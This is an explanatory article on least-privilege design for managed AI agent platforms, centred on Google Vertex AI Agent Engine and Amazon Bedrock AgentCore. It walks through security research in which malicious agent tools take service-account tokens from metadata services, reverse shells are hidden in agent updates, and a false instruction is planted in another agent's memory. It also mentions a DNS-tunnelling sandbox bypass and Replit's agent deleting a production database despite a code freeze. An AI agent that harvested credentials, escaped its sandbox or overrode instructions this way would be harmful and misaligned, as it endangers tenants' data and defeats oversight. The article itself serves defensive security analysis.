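# Least-privilege design for AI agent platforms that assume benign tenants

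## Permissions, tenants and trust on an agent platform

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool can be a database query, a shell command, an outgoing email or anything else that has an effect outside the model. Large cloud companies now rent out managed platforms for agents. The customer supplies instructions and sometimes code, and the provider runs the agent, stores its memory, manages its passwords and connects it to other systems.

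A tenant is a party that shares a system with others and that the system should keep apart from them. On an agent platform, the tenant is usually a customer, though a single user or agent can also count as one. Least privilege is the rule that a person or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Several agent platforms of 2025 and 2026 departed from this rule in their default settings, by giving agents broad permissions or by running parts of the service on infrastructure that tenants shared. Such designs are safe only under the benign-tenant assumption, which is that no tenant will attack, fall under an attacker's control or make a harmful mistake.

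Microsoft and Google use "tenant" in narrower senses, which can be confusing. At Microsoft, a tenant is an organisation's directory of users, groups and applications, so a single tenant normally contains all of a customer's employees and agents. In Google Cloud, where a project is the basic container for cloud resources, a "tenant project" is one that Google itself runs to provide a service to a customer.

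### What the platform supplies

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the agent platform from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is a convenient example because its documentation is so detailed. AWS's *What is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore?* lists thirteen component services, including a runtime that hosts the agent's code and a payments service that lets an agent spend money up to a limit the customer sets. The memory service keeps information between conversations, and several agents can share one store. A gateway turns a company's existing programming interfaces into tools. The platform also has a browser and a code interpreter that takes programs the agent has just written and runs them in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine them.

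A credential is whatever a program presents to prove that it may do something, and much of what an agent platform does is hand out credentials. The identity service holds passwords and tokens for outside services such as Slack or Salesforce. According to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*, its token vault releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that first obtained it.

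### One request, credential by credential

A single question to an agent can involve six of them. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a chat agent shared by a company's Sales and Finance departments. Sales staff are allowed to see contracts and the sales pipeline, while Finance staff are allowed to see invoices and payment records. Suppose someone in Sales asks for customer contracts.

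The employee first signs in with the company's identity provider, which returns an access token and an ID token. Each is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed statement of who the user is, which here also includes the user's department. The chat application sends both tokens to the AgentCore runtime along with the question. The runtime checks the access token's signature, expiry date and issuer, and compares the department with a list of permitted ones. If any check fails, the runtime rejects the request before any agent code runs. Otherwise it exchanges the access token for a workload access token, which ties the user's identity to the agent's and works only inside AgentCore.

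The agent then starts under what AWS calls an execution role. A role is a named set of permissions that a principal can take on, and a principal is any human or machine identity to which a system grants permissions. This execution role has no access of its own to the customer database, so the agent has to send the user's ID token to AWS's Security Token Service, which returns temporary credentials that last fifteen minutes and carry the tag "Sales". The database's access rule compares that tag with the records' keys and denies access to anything outside the Sales partition.

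Salesforce cannot read AWS's tags, so the agent gets access to Salesforce records through an on-behalf-of token exchange. The agent presents its workload access token to the identity service, which obtains a Salesforce token for the user. Salesforce then applies its own sharing rules. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) announced the general availability of this exchange in April 2026.

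The document store is the weak spot because the agent searches it with its execution role and adds the filter, "Department equals Sales", to its own query. An agent that left the filter out would get Finance's documents too. AWS acknowledges that its permission system cannot inspect the filter and suggests separate stores for customers who want stricter isolation.

The agent, as AWS puts it, has no awareness of who is asking, and a filter in the agent's code is a single point of failure. The permission checks therefore belong in the database and in Salesforce, which reject a forbidden request regardless of the agent's reasoning.

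A less careful customer would put every permission into the execution role, and the agent would work just as well in a demonstration. But AWS points out in a security blog post about agents' access to cloud resources that the runtime's settings cannot narrow the execution role for a single invocation. Every request from every user would therefore run with all of the role's permissions. Other code on the machine can use the role too. The machine has a metadata service, an internal address where it can fetch information about itself, including its credentials, and AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code or actor inside the machine can call it. If an agent writes and runs a few lines of code at a stranger's suggestion, that code can expose the credentials for the whole role.

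### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Such a customer breaks a rule that is half a century old. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave the main benefit as limiting the damage from an accident or error, which matters even when there is no attacker. The rule also makes improper use of a privilege less likely and leaves investigators fewer programs to check after a misuse.

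Three other principles in the same paper matter for agent platforms. Fail-safe defaults means that access starts at none and the designer must justify each grant. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock someone out, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in without anyone noticing. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Least common mechanism means minimizing the machinery that users share, because information could pass from one user to another through any shared piece. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of these principles as warnings, and a design that violates one may still be sound.

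Least privilege determines how much authority a program has, but not whose authority it is using at a given moment. Hardy's classic 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, illustrates this second problem with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could record usage statistics in a file named STAT. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file named BILL. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose BILL. Because the compiler had a licence to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

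Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own licence, but no way to specify which one it was using. A confused deputy is a program led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority.

Least privilege would have saved the billing file, because the compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX but had permission to write them all. But Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. Even if the compiler could write only that file, a user could still name STAT as the destination for debugging output and wipe out the statistics. The compiler needs to write STAT, so its permission can't usefully be narrowed any further. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would write debugging output only through a token supplied by the user. The on-behalf-of exchange is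 similar, in that the agent reaches Salesforce with the authority of the user who made the request.

Hardy's confused deputy problem recurs with agents in a more complicated form. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, traces this to a separation of parties. The user who requests a task, the model that picks an action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be distinct. A valid credential is then little evidence that the user had any right to the result.

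### Measuring excess privilege

A permission is a pair: an action, and a resource on which the principal may perform it. Reading the contracts table is one pair and deleting the contracts table is another. Let G be the set of pairs that the customer or the platform has granted to an agent, and N the set of pairs that the agent needs for its work. The excess privilege is the set

G \ N,

that is, every pair in G that is not in N. Its share of the whole is

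|G \ N| / |G|,

where the bars stand for the number of pairs in a set. A share of 0 means that the agent holds nothing superfluous, and a share near 1 means that almost everything it holds is superfluous.

An account has 50 storage buckets, and an agent needs to read one of them. Someone grants it permission to read, write and delete, with a wildcard (an asterisk that applies a permission rule to every resource of a kind) in place of the bucket's name. G now has 3 × 50 = 150 pairs and N has one, so the unneeded share is 149/150, or 99.3%. Dropping write and delete but keeping the wildcard lowers the share only to 49/50, or 98%. Naming the bucket but keeping all three actions lowers it to 2/3. In this example the wildcard accounts for most of the excess. It also makes the excess grow, because each new bucket adds three pairs to the original grant without anyone deciding to grant them.

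G is useful for comparing roles but a poor way to rank dangers, because it counts all pairs alike. Naming the bucket leaves only two superfluous pairs, but one of them lets the agent delete the data it exists to read. G also counts each permission separately. If an agent can read a file that contains another program's password, it can do everything that program may do, and G does not include that access. An agent's reach, meaning everything it can read or change directly or through other agents and services, can therefore be far larger than its list of permissions. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of a series of permitted actions among the main unsolved problems in the field.

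The permissions an agent needs also change from task to task. An assistant that books travel and files expenses needs different permissions for each task. A role that fits the whole job exactly still grants many permissions that any one task doesn't need, which is why some researchers try to compute permissions task by task.

### Four boundaries

Excess privilege does its harm by carrying someone across a line that ought to hold. An agent platform has four of these.

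One trust boundary separates customers from each other. On AgentCore, every session gets a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own processor share, memory and file system, and the platform destroys it when the session ends. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* makes AWS responsible for this isolation.

Agents within a single customer's account also need to be separated from each other. A company might have one agent that answers support questions and another that pays suppliers. They run in separate microVMs, but both use the same account's resources, and only their roles limit which of those resources each can reach. A wildcard in a role may give one agent access to the other's resources, and a shared memory store may expose one agent's data to the other. The customer is responsible for these roles, even if it only accepted the ones the provider's tools wrote.

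The boundary between two users of the same agent is easy to overlook. AWS states that AgentCore "does not enforce session-to-user mappings", so the customer's application must track which session belongs to which user. In the platform's default sign-in mode, which uses signed AWS requests instead of JWTs, the application can pass the user's name in a header, but AWS does not verify the name. AWS's *Authenticate and authorize with Inbound Auth and Outbound Auth* warns that one user can pose as another if the application copies the name from whatever the client sends.

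Customer and provider each pose a risk to the other, because the provider's services act inside the customer's account and the customer's code runs on the provider's machines. AgentCore, for example, assumes each customer's execution role to run that customer's agents. AWS advises customers to add conditions to the role that name their own account and runtime; otherwise the service could become a confused deputy and assume the role for the wrong party. The customer's code runs in a microVM that also contains a small management server belonging to the platform. According to AWS, this server holds no critical code and cannot access other sessions, so a customer who takes it over gains only what is already in that session. These are AWS's statements about its own design, not test results.

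### Why a tenant may not be benign

Some customers are malicious. Saltzer and Schroeder already thought the biggest complication of a shared, remotely used computer was that the intruder "may be an otherwise legitimate user". Almost anyone can buy an account on a public cloud, and on an agent platform they can buy the ability to run code next to other customers' code.

An honest customer may also own a hijacked agent. Prompt injection is text that someone places in an agent's input, such as an email or a web page, to make the agent follow an outsider's instructions. NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the technology, which draws no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and proposes thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could redesign the operating system so that the compiler kept its two authorities apart,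 but language models may never have a complete fix. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reported this as the agency's view in December 2025. Hostile text is also hard to block at its source, because the agent's job often requires reading that source. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an inbox is both a resource that the agent has permission to open and a channel through which any stranger can write to the agent.

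An agent can also do harm without an attacker. AWS gives the example of an agent meant to delete temporary files that mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it. In July 2025, the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze and despite an instruction to show every change first (SFist, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually, and Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of development and production databases. A permission check cannot distinguish between error, hijacking and malice, because in each case the credential is valid and the role allows the action.

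### Fixed code and untrusted tenants

Broad permissions do less harm in ordinary cloud software because programmers decide what it will do before it runs. AWS observes that a reviewer can read the source, identify every call it makes and grant the permissions for those calls. If the reviewer grants too many, the extra permissions mostly go unused. A billing program with an unneeded permission to delete customer records does not delete any, because its code has no instruction to do so, and an attacker would have to find a flaw in the program to use that permission. Human administrators often have broad permissions too, but they usually know which database is the production one.

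Neither safeguard carries over to an agent. The model chooses its tool calls at run time, and Pirch and colleagues note that even a "skill", a written description of how to do a task, can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text. Reading the code shows which tools are available but not which ones the agent will use. AWS therefore tells customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it has, and to decide which permissions to grant by considering how much damage their use would cause. Ordinary software mostly stays within N, however large G is, but an agent may use any permission in G. It can also make thousands of calls in a few seconds.

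The difference is one of degree. Hardy's compiler was ordinary software, and a single file name was enough to make it harm its owner. Cloud providers have also never had good reason to trust the code that strangers run on their hardware, and they have spent decades building isolation on the assumption that this code can't be trusted.

In *The Untrusted Tenant*, Zenla and Huang argue that platforms should treat every agent as untrusted, including a customer's own. No one can guarantee that a model is safe, they say, but engineers can enforce limits on what it can reach. Much of their method already exists in the cloud, including a separate operating-system kernel for each workload, a network that is closed by default, and credentials that expire with the session. Agents differ from earlier tenants in that they write their own actions as they run. Zenla and Huang therefore consider two measures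 indispensable: an identity for each session, without which nobody could work out afterwards who did what, and a boundary that presumes compromise from the first request. They put little faith in human approval of individual actions, because agents take far more actions than anyone can inspect.

Zenla is chief technology officer of Edera, an infrastructure company, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument is also limited, because an agent whose job is to edit customer records can ruin them however well the platform isolates it. Still, Pirch and colleagues, who work at research institutes in Germany, reach much the same position by comparing agents with operating systems. In their comparison, the model corresponds to the untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, and tools to system calls. All four open-source agents they examined mixed trusted and untrusted text in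 one context and enforced file permissions at the same privilege level at which they processed input. The study excluded hosted and managed coding assistants on the grounds that these control the environment, tools and privileges more tightly.

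## Google Vertex AI Agent Engine and its default service agent

Managed hosting does not by itself keep an agent's privileges narrow. On Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine, agents ran by default under an account that could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. Google renamed all of Vertex AI in April 2026, and Agent Engine became Agent Runtime, according to LeMagIT's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Two security companies had examined the platform by then. The more detailed study is *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks. The Hacker News (2026) covered the study in March 2026 and named Ofir Shaty as the researcher.

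### Three projects and one shared account

An agent on this platform involves three Google Cloud projects. The consumer project belongs to the customer and contains its storage buckets and databases. The producer project belongs to Google and contains the service, including the container images at the core of the agent runtime. The tenant project, where the agent runs, also belongs to Google but is dedicated to a single deployment. Agents on Dialogflow CX had less separation because they shared a runtime.

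The agent runs outside the customer's project but usually has work to do inside it, so it needs an identity that the project recognises. By default, this was the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. A service agent is an account, not an AI agent. Google creates and manages it so that one of Google's services can reach a customer's resources, and Google Cloud's *Service agents* explains that Google automatically grants the account its role on the project. The customer does not write the role and may never look at it. Each project has one such account for each Google product, so all agents deployed in a project with the default settings shared the same account.

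According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, the platform also needs this service agent to import container images that customers supply. A currency converter or support bot does not need to download container images once it is running. But the deployment system and the customer's code used the same identity, so each had the other's permissions. This probably explains why an agent had access to Google's internal images.

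### How a tool obtained the credentials

Unit 42 built an agent with Google's Agent Development Kit and gave it a malicious tool. The deployment process saved the agent as a pickle file, which stores Python objects, and Agent Engine loaded and ran it. Whenever someone called the agent, the tool sent a request to the machine's metadata service. The response contained an access token for the service agent, the name of the project hosting the agent, and a list of the Google services the token covered. The agent then returned all of this in its answer.

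As on AgentCore, the metadata service supplies credentials to any code on the machine, including Google's own code, tools the customer wrote and tools someone slipped in. The researchers therefore did not have to break the service to get credentials.

### What the token opened

In the consumer project, the token let Unit 42 list all Cloud Storage buckets and read everything in them. The section heading in Unit 42's report, "From Agent to Storage Admin", overstates this access, because the four storage permissions listed in the report allow viewing and listing buckets and their objects, but not writing or deleting. Read access is still serious if a bucket contains customer records or a password that would give the agent access to another system.

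Most of this access was excess privilege. An agent that only converts currencies doesn't need access to any bucket, but it could read every bucket in the project, including any the customer created later.

The token also gave access to restricted repositories in Google's producer project. Unit 42 found their names in the logs of its own deployment. Neither an ordinary user account nor the customer's own service account could open them, but the service agent could download the images inside. It could also list the repositories' contents, which included other restricted images the researchers had not known about.

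Unit 42 argues that the images give an attacker a blueprint for finding further vulnerabilities. They might, but a well-built service should stay secure even if its code is published. Saltzer and Schroeder also made this a principle, which they called open design. Having an image does not give an attacker access to anyone's data. It is more telling that Google restricted these repositories and then let an account that ran customers' code read them.

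In the tenant project, the token gave access to the buckets that held the agent's deployment files: a list of software packages, the pickled code, and an archive with the Dockerfile, which has the instructions for building the agent's container. The Dockerfile contained the names of internal Google projects and buckets, and the pickled code revealed some of Google's proprietary source code. According to Python's documentation, loading a pickle from an untrusted source can run arbitrary code, so an attacker who replaced the file might gain lasting control of the agent. Unit 42 raised this as a concern but did not test it.

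### What stayed closed

The researchers tried to open one of the buckets named in the Dockerfile, but it was restricted and the service agent lacked permission to access it.

Unit 42 also asked Google about a much worse possibility, that a customer could alter the production images and so poison other customers' agents. Google replied that the service agent cannot change those images because of controls that nobody can override. Unit 42 accepted this assurance, and the study describes no attempt to test it. Unit 42 got from an agent into the rest of its owner's project, and from a customer's code into Google's infrastructure, but the study reports no access to another customer's data.

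Unit 42 wrote its own malicious agent and ran it in a controlled environment, so the experiment shows what code inside an agent could take but not how an attacker would get code there. Unit 42 suggests that an attacker could hide a payload in a ready-made agent that developers download and deploy. Prompt injection might be another route if the agent has a tool that runs code the model has written, though Unit 42 did not demonstrate such an attack.

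### OAuth scopes and IAM

The finding that sounds most alarming concerns Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and it is also the one that opened nothing.

Google applies two separate tests to a call made with an access token. OAuth is a standard for issuing programs with limited tokens, and an OAuth scope limits which of Google's programming interfaces a token works with. Identity and Access Management (IAM) is the system of grants that determines which principal may perform which action on which resource. A call has to pass both tests. If S is the set of calls that the token's scopes allow, and I is the set of calls that IAM allows its owner, the token is good for

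S ∩ I,

the calls that are in both sets.

The default scopes on Agent Engine were very broad. They extended beyond Google Cloud to Google Workspace, the company's office suite, and customers could not edit them. But access also required a grant, and the service agent had none for Workspace by default, so it could not reach anyone's email, calendar or documents. Unit 42 acknowledges that the missing grants are an effective boundary.

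Its objection is that only document permissions protect Workspace data, when token scopes could have been a second boundary. If an administrator later gives the service agent access to some Workspace documents because one agent needs them, the token's existing scopes would let that agent, and every other agent in the project that uses the shared account, read them immediately. A token with narrower scopes would have stopped the other agents, or at least forced someone to make a second decision.

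### A user who could only update an agent

Two months before the Unit 42 report, another security company, XM Cyber, published *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), which reached the same service agent from a different starting point. The attacker is a user who has few permissions in the customer's project but is allowed to update an existing agent.

Shparaga and Hasson hid a reverse shell in an ordinary currency-conversion tool. A reverse shell is a program that connects out to the attacker's computer and accepts commands from it. An update normally places the new code in a storage bucket first, but they found that a public bucket in any account would do, so the attacker needed no storage permissions in the victim's account. Once the update was in place, a question that triggered the tool would start the shell, whether it came from the attacker or an unsuspecting user. The attacker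 could then request the service agent's token from the metadata service.

The token had the four storage permissions that Unit 42 later listed. It also gave access to agents' chat sessions and memories. Shparaga and Hasson stress that an attacker could read these, but the permissions they list also include updating sessions and a wildcard for every action on memories. An attacker could probably change what other agents in the project remember.

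Unit 42 left open the question of who would put the code there. In this attack, it could realistically be a resentful employee or someone who has stolen a junior developer's password. Shparaga and Hasson call the result a confused deputy attack, and the term fits because the platform ran a user's code with its own authority, which let that user read files they had no right to. Permission to update an agent is still significant, since anyone who can replace an agent's code controls that agent under any design. The choice of account determines how much of the rest of the project they can reach.

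Their second attack required even fewer permissions. Ray is a library for spreading computation over many machines, and Google offers it as part of Vertex AI. A user with the read-only Viewer role could open a Ray cluster in Google's web console, click a link labelled "Head node interactive shell" and get full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. On that machine, the user could then obtain a token for a different account, the Custom Code Service Agent, from the metadata service.

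That account's IAM role allowed it to obtain access tokens for service accounts, which could have opened up much more of the project, but the token's limited scopes blocked the IAM operations the researchers tried. The scopes did cover storage, logs and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, so a user with a view-only role could write to all three. Narrow scopes therefore partly made up for broad grants on Ray, while Agent Engine had broad scopes and relied on missing grants to limit access.

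### "Working as intended"

Google told XM Cyber that the services were "working as intended" but forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. AWS gave a similar answer about the roles its AgentCore toolkit creates.

Google was right in the narrow sense that no component had malfunctioned and the service agent's permissions were public. Unit 42 took its full list of them from Google's documentation. But the design was safe only if everyone allowed to update an agent, and every piece of code inside it, could be trusted with every bucket in the project. It therefore applied the benign-tenant assumption to a customer's own staff and software.

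Both research firms sell security products. Unit 42's report closes with several paragraphs on Palo Alto Networks' tools for protecting agents, and XM Cyber's page advertises its services for managing security exposure. This is a reason for caution about their talk of double agents and insider threats. But the main finding does not depend on either company's word, because two teams obtained credentials for the same account from the same internal address and list the same storage permissions, and Google treated the behaviour as real in its replies. The evidence about Google's internal images is weaker because it comes only from Unit 42, though the report includes screenshots of the repositories and of the refusals that ordinary users received. Neither team describes an attack on an actual customer.

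### A service account of the customer's own

Google first responded to Unit 42 by revising its documentation, which now describes the accounts and resources the platform uses. Google also changed how the development kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's published code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not describe that change as a security fix, and in its account of Google's response it mentions no reduction in the service agent's role.

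Google's main proposed remedy was "bring your own service account". The customer creates an account, grants it only the roles that the agent's code requires and names it when deploying the agent. An agent that summarises contracts could then have read access only to the contracts bucket. This would have stopped Unit 42's tool from reading the rest of the project. It would probably also have kept the tool out of Google's image repositories, because Unit 42 could not access them with the customer's own service account.

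With a custom account, Google Cloud also requires whoever deploys the agent to hold the Service Account User role on that account, which authorises them to act through it. In XM Cyber's attack, permission to update the agent was enough to use the default account's permissions. If Google also requires the role for updates, a user without it could not gain a custom account's permissions just by replacing the agent's code.

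Customers have to apply the remedy themselves, and some of Google's advice gives agents more access than they need. The setup guide says that a custom account will likely need the Agent Platform User role. Google tells developers to get this role to use Agent Runtime, so it presumably covers creating and updating agents, which few deployed agents have to do. The guide also explains how to add roles to the default service agent when an agent needs more access. If a customer adds access to support tickets for one agent and to payment records for another, both agents can read the tickets and the records.

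Separate projects offer some protection even when the service agent's permissions are too broad, because its automatic role covers only its own project. Unit 42's agent could not have accessed buckets in other projects unless someone had granted access to them. Google Cloud's *Set up a project for a team* recommends keeping sensitive data in one project and the agent platform's resources in another, and putting less trusted code in its own project with a very limited service account.

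A custom account does not protect the token itself. A malicious tool could still request the token from the metadata service and send it to an attacker, who could use it from another computer until it expired.

### Agent Identity and bound tokens

Google later introduced Agent Identity, which addresses both the shared account and the portable token. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* presents it as a new type of principal, distinct from people and service accounts. Each agent gets its own identity, with much narrower default permissions. It can write logs and call models across the project, but it can reach only its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. With these defaults, Unit 42's agent could not have read customer buckets. XM Cyber's intruder could have reached only the compromised agent's conversations and memories, although those may still involve many users.

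An ordinary access token works for anyone who presents it. Binding makes the token useless without a matching cryptographic key. Google Cloud describes the main parts of this process.

1. When the customer deploys the agent, Google gives it a unique name under SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. It also issues an X.509 certificate, a signed document that ties this name to a public key. The agent's environment holds the matching private key. The certificate lasts 24 hours, and Google renews it automatically.
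2. The agent requests an access token, and Google binds the token to that certificate.
3. To call a service such as Cloud Storage, the agent opens a connection with mutual TLS. This is an encrypted connection in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the corresponding private key.
4. Google accepts the token only if the certificate on the connection is the one to which the token is bound.

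When a call goes through Google's Agent Gateway, which stands between agents and their tools, the agent also signs a small proof for each request with its private key, a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession. According to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, a token presented outside its intended runtime produces a 401 error. If Unit 42's tool had returned a bound token, the researchers could not have used that token alone from their own computers.

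But the tool did not have to send the token anywhere, because it ran inside the agent, where the token works. In an example from Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, the program presents its certificate and a private key stored as a file in the container. Malicious code in the same container could do the same. If the customer had given the agent access to every bucket, the code could read them all and return the contents in the agent's answer, as Unit 42's tool did with the credentials. A prompt injection could be simpler still, because a hijacked agent can misuse its ordinary tools without the attacker obtaining a token.

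Because the private key is readable, an intruder could copy it along with the certificate and the token. The intruder would then have everything mutual TLS requires and could in principle connect from elsewhere until the credentials expired. Google states that bound tokens cannot be replayed outside the trusted runtime. For that to hold against this intruder, Google would have to check something about the runtime besides possession of the key.

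Customers can also turn token binding off with a single setting, which exists for agents that have to share tokens, though Google strongly discourages its use. Because every agent has its own identity, an agent that replaces a deleted one gets none of the old grants, even if its code is identical. The old grants stay in the access rules until someone removes them. If a team automatically replaces its agents this way, the agents may keep losing access, and the easiest fix is to grant permissions to all agents in the project at once. Google recommends this for routine permissions such as logging, and individual grants for sensitive data. A hurried team could easily put both in the project-wide grant and end up with the shared, broad access that Agent Identity was meant to replace.

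### The default in late 2026

Agent Identity is still optional on Agent Runtime. In April 2026, just after the Unit 42 study, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommended it but labelled it a preview. By August the guide had dropped that label but still listed the shared Reasoning Engine Service Agent as the default. The Chinese edition of the identity guide, Google Cloud's *搭配 Agent Runtime 使用代理身分*, shows the same arrangement in December 2026, with customers having to request an agent identity explicitly when they create an agent.

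Google chose differently for Cloud Run, its general service for running containers. Google Cloud's *为 Cloud Run 配置 Agent Platform 功能* says that a workload declared to be an agent must use an agent identity, and that its certificate is on by default. Requiring an identity for each agent is evidently practical on at least one Google service. Google may have kept the older default on Agent Runtime to avoid breaking deployments that depend on the service agent's permissions, but that would not explain why new agents get it too.

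In its December guide, Google advises customers not to give the shared service agents access to stored secrets, and to grant each secret only to the individual agent that needs it. Google also recommends a rule that denies all agent identities permission to create, delete or update agents, so that a hijacked agent cannot rewrite another one. Because the rule applies only to agents, a human user with the update permission can still replace an agent's code. XM Cyber's advice to restrict that permission tightly therefore applies whichever identity the agent uses.

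## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and the roles its starter toolkit creates

Giving each agent its own identity does little to limit access if every identity has the same broad permissions. On Google's platform, all the agents in a project shared one account by default. The starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore creates a separate role for each agent, but Unit 42 reported in April 2026 that an agent with such a role could reach every other AgentCore agent in the same AWS account, a problem the researchers called "Agent God Mode". In an earlier study of AgentCore, they bypassed the code interpreter's sandbox with DNS tunnelling, which sends data out inside the lookups that computers use to find each other's addresses.

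### What the toolkit creates

The starter toolkit is a command-line program that saves developers from setting up each AWS service by hand. Depending on the configuration, a single command creates the runtime that hosts the agent, a memory store, an execution role and a repository in AWS's Elastic Container Registry (ECR) for the agent's container image, which packages its code and supporting software.

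AWS's toolkit guide, *Runtime Permissions*, explains that the toolkit creates an execution role whenever the developer does not name an existing one. The role's name ends in a ten-character code computed from the agent's name, so agents with different names get different roles. An administrator could therefore narrow one agent's permissions without affecting another's, which Google's shared account did not allow. But Unit 42 found that the permissions in these roles contained wildcards where the toolkit could have named the agent's own resources.

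### The wildcard grants

The first wildcard covered memory stores, which keep an agent's conversations with its users and facts drawn from them. The toolkit's policy let an agent create events, read events and retrieve records in any memory store in the account. An attacker who controlled one agent could read what customers had told another, or plant false entries for that agent to act on later. The attacker needed only the store's identifier.

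The policy also let an agent download any container image in the account, including images for software unrelated to agents. An image can contain source code, proprietary algorithms and internal files. A support agent does not download images while it answers questions. AgentCore probably uses the execution role to fetch the agent's own image at startup, which would mean that the platform and the customer's code share an identity, as they did at Google. Even then, the role needs access only to the repository that holds that image.

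A third grant let an agent run code on any code interpreter in the account. Interpreters have their own roles, so the agent could indirectly use permissions that its own role lacked.

Finally, any agent could invoke any other agent. An agent that tells customers about opening hours could send instructions to one that pays suppliers, which could carry them out with its own tools and permissions. The second agent's model might refuse a suspicious request, but this isn't guaranteed, and the permission system would already have approved the call.

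The term "God Mode" is an exaggeration, because the wildcards covered AgentCore and the image registry, not the customer's databases, storage buckets or user accounts. An attacker could reach those only through an interpreter or agent with a more powerful role. The grants also applied only within a single AWS account, so they did not expose one AWS customer to another. But a software company that ran an agent for each of its clients in a single account could have exposed those clients to each other.

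### From an image to another agent's memory

The identifier was the only thing keeping an agent out of another agent's memory, and it was not a secret that anyone had taken care to protect. Unit 42 showed how an attacker could find it:

1. The compromised agent uses its role to request an authorisation token for ECR.
2. The attacker logs in to the registry with this token and downloads the target agent's image.
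3. Among the files in the image is one called `env-output.txt`, which contains the identifier of the target's memory store. The one that Unit 42 found was `ori_agent_01_mem-AsDiQiDikR`, the agent's name followed by "mem" and ten apparently random characters.
4. The compromised agent uses the identifier to read or alter the target's memory.

Each grant was excessive by itself, but together they did more harm. Access to the image let an attacker read the identifier instead of having to guess the ten characters, and access to the memory let them use it. The identifier worked something like Hardy's capability, a token that both names a resource and grants access to it, except that the toolkit left it in a file that every agent in the account could download.

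Unit 42's screenshots show the downloaded image and the recovered identifier, but not the contents of another agent's memory. In *AgentCore or AgentSore*, Torkura (2026) retrieved such contents in a simulation he built, which creates an attacking agent and a victim agent in one account. With the toolkit's wildcard role attached to the attacker, a single request returned the victim's conversation history, including passwords for other systems, revenue figures and customer-support exchanges, presumably all test data. Torkura is chief technology officer of Mitigant, which sells simulated cloud attacks.

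The attacking agent then wrote a malicious instruction into the victim's memory. AgentCore periodically condenses raw conversation events into longer-lasting records, so the instruction carried over into later sessions. The attack took less than a minute, but Torkura reports that the instruction made every future reply leak data.

The test's logs include a call that lists the account's memory stores. If the toolkit's role allowed that call, an attacker could have obtained the identifiers without downloading any image. But Torkura describes the identifier as the only barrier, so some other part of the simulation may have made the call.

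A customer might not have noticed such an attack. CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, does not log memory reads, memory writes, interpreter sessions or agent invocations unless the customer turns on an extra category of events. Even then, it hides their contents, so an investigator could tell that one agent had written to another's memory, but not what it had written.

### The interpreter as a confused deputy

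An agent that has to analyse a spreadsheet may write a short program and send it to a code interpreter. The interpreter runs the program under the interpreter's own role, regardless of the agent's permissions. For example, a company might give its finance agent an interpreter that can read the payroll files so the agent can compare salaries.

Suppose an attacker controls the company's support agent, whose role gives it no access to payroll. The support agent opens a session on finance's interpreter. AWS checks whether the support agent may use that interpreter, and the wildcard allows it. The agent then sends a few lines of Python that read the payroll files. AWS checks whether the interpreter's role may read them, and it may. The interpreter returns the salaries. Both checks worked correctly, but AWS never checked whether the support agent itself was allowed to read the payroll files.

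This makes the interpreter a confused deputy that is easier to exploit than Hardy's compiler, because it accepts a whole program, while the compiler accepted a file name from its user.

*AWS AgentCore*, by the cloud security company Sonrai Security, had already concluded that anyone who can invoke a custom interpreter can effectively assume its role. Sonrai also tested whether the interpreter's "Sandbox" network setting would prevent this. Calls to many AWS services failed, but several operations on S3, AWS's file storage service, still worked, so payroll files stored there might remain exposed.

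The conditions that AWS recommends to prevent confused-deputy attacks do not help here, because they do not restrict who can run code in Finance's interpreter. The interpreter meets the conditions, since it is the resource that is supposed to have the role.

A different rule in AWS's guidance does address this. An execution role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the resource it belongs to. Let P be the set of permissions that the interpreter's role holds, and let A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ be the permissions of the agents that can invoke it. The rule then requires

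P ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ,

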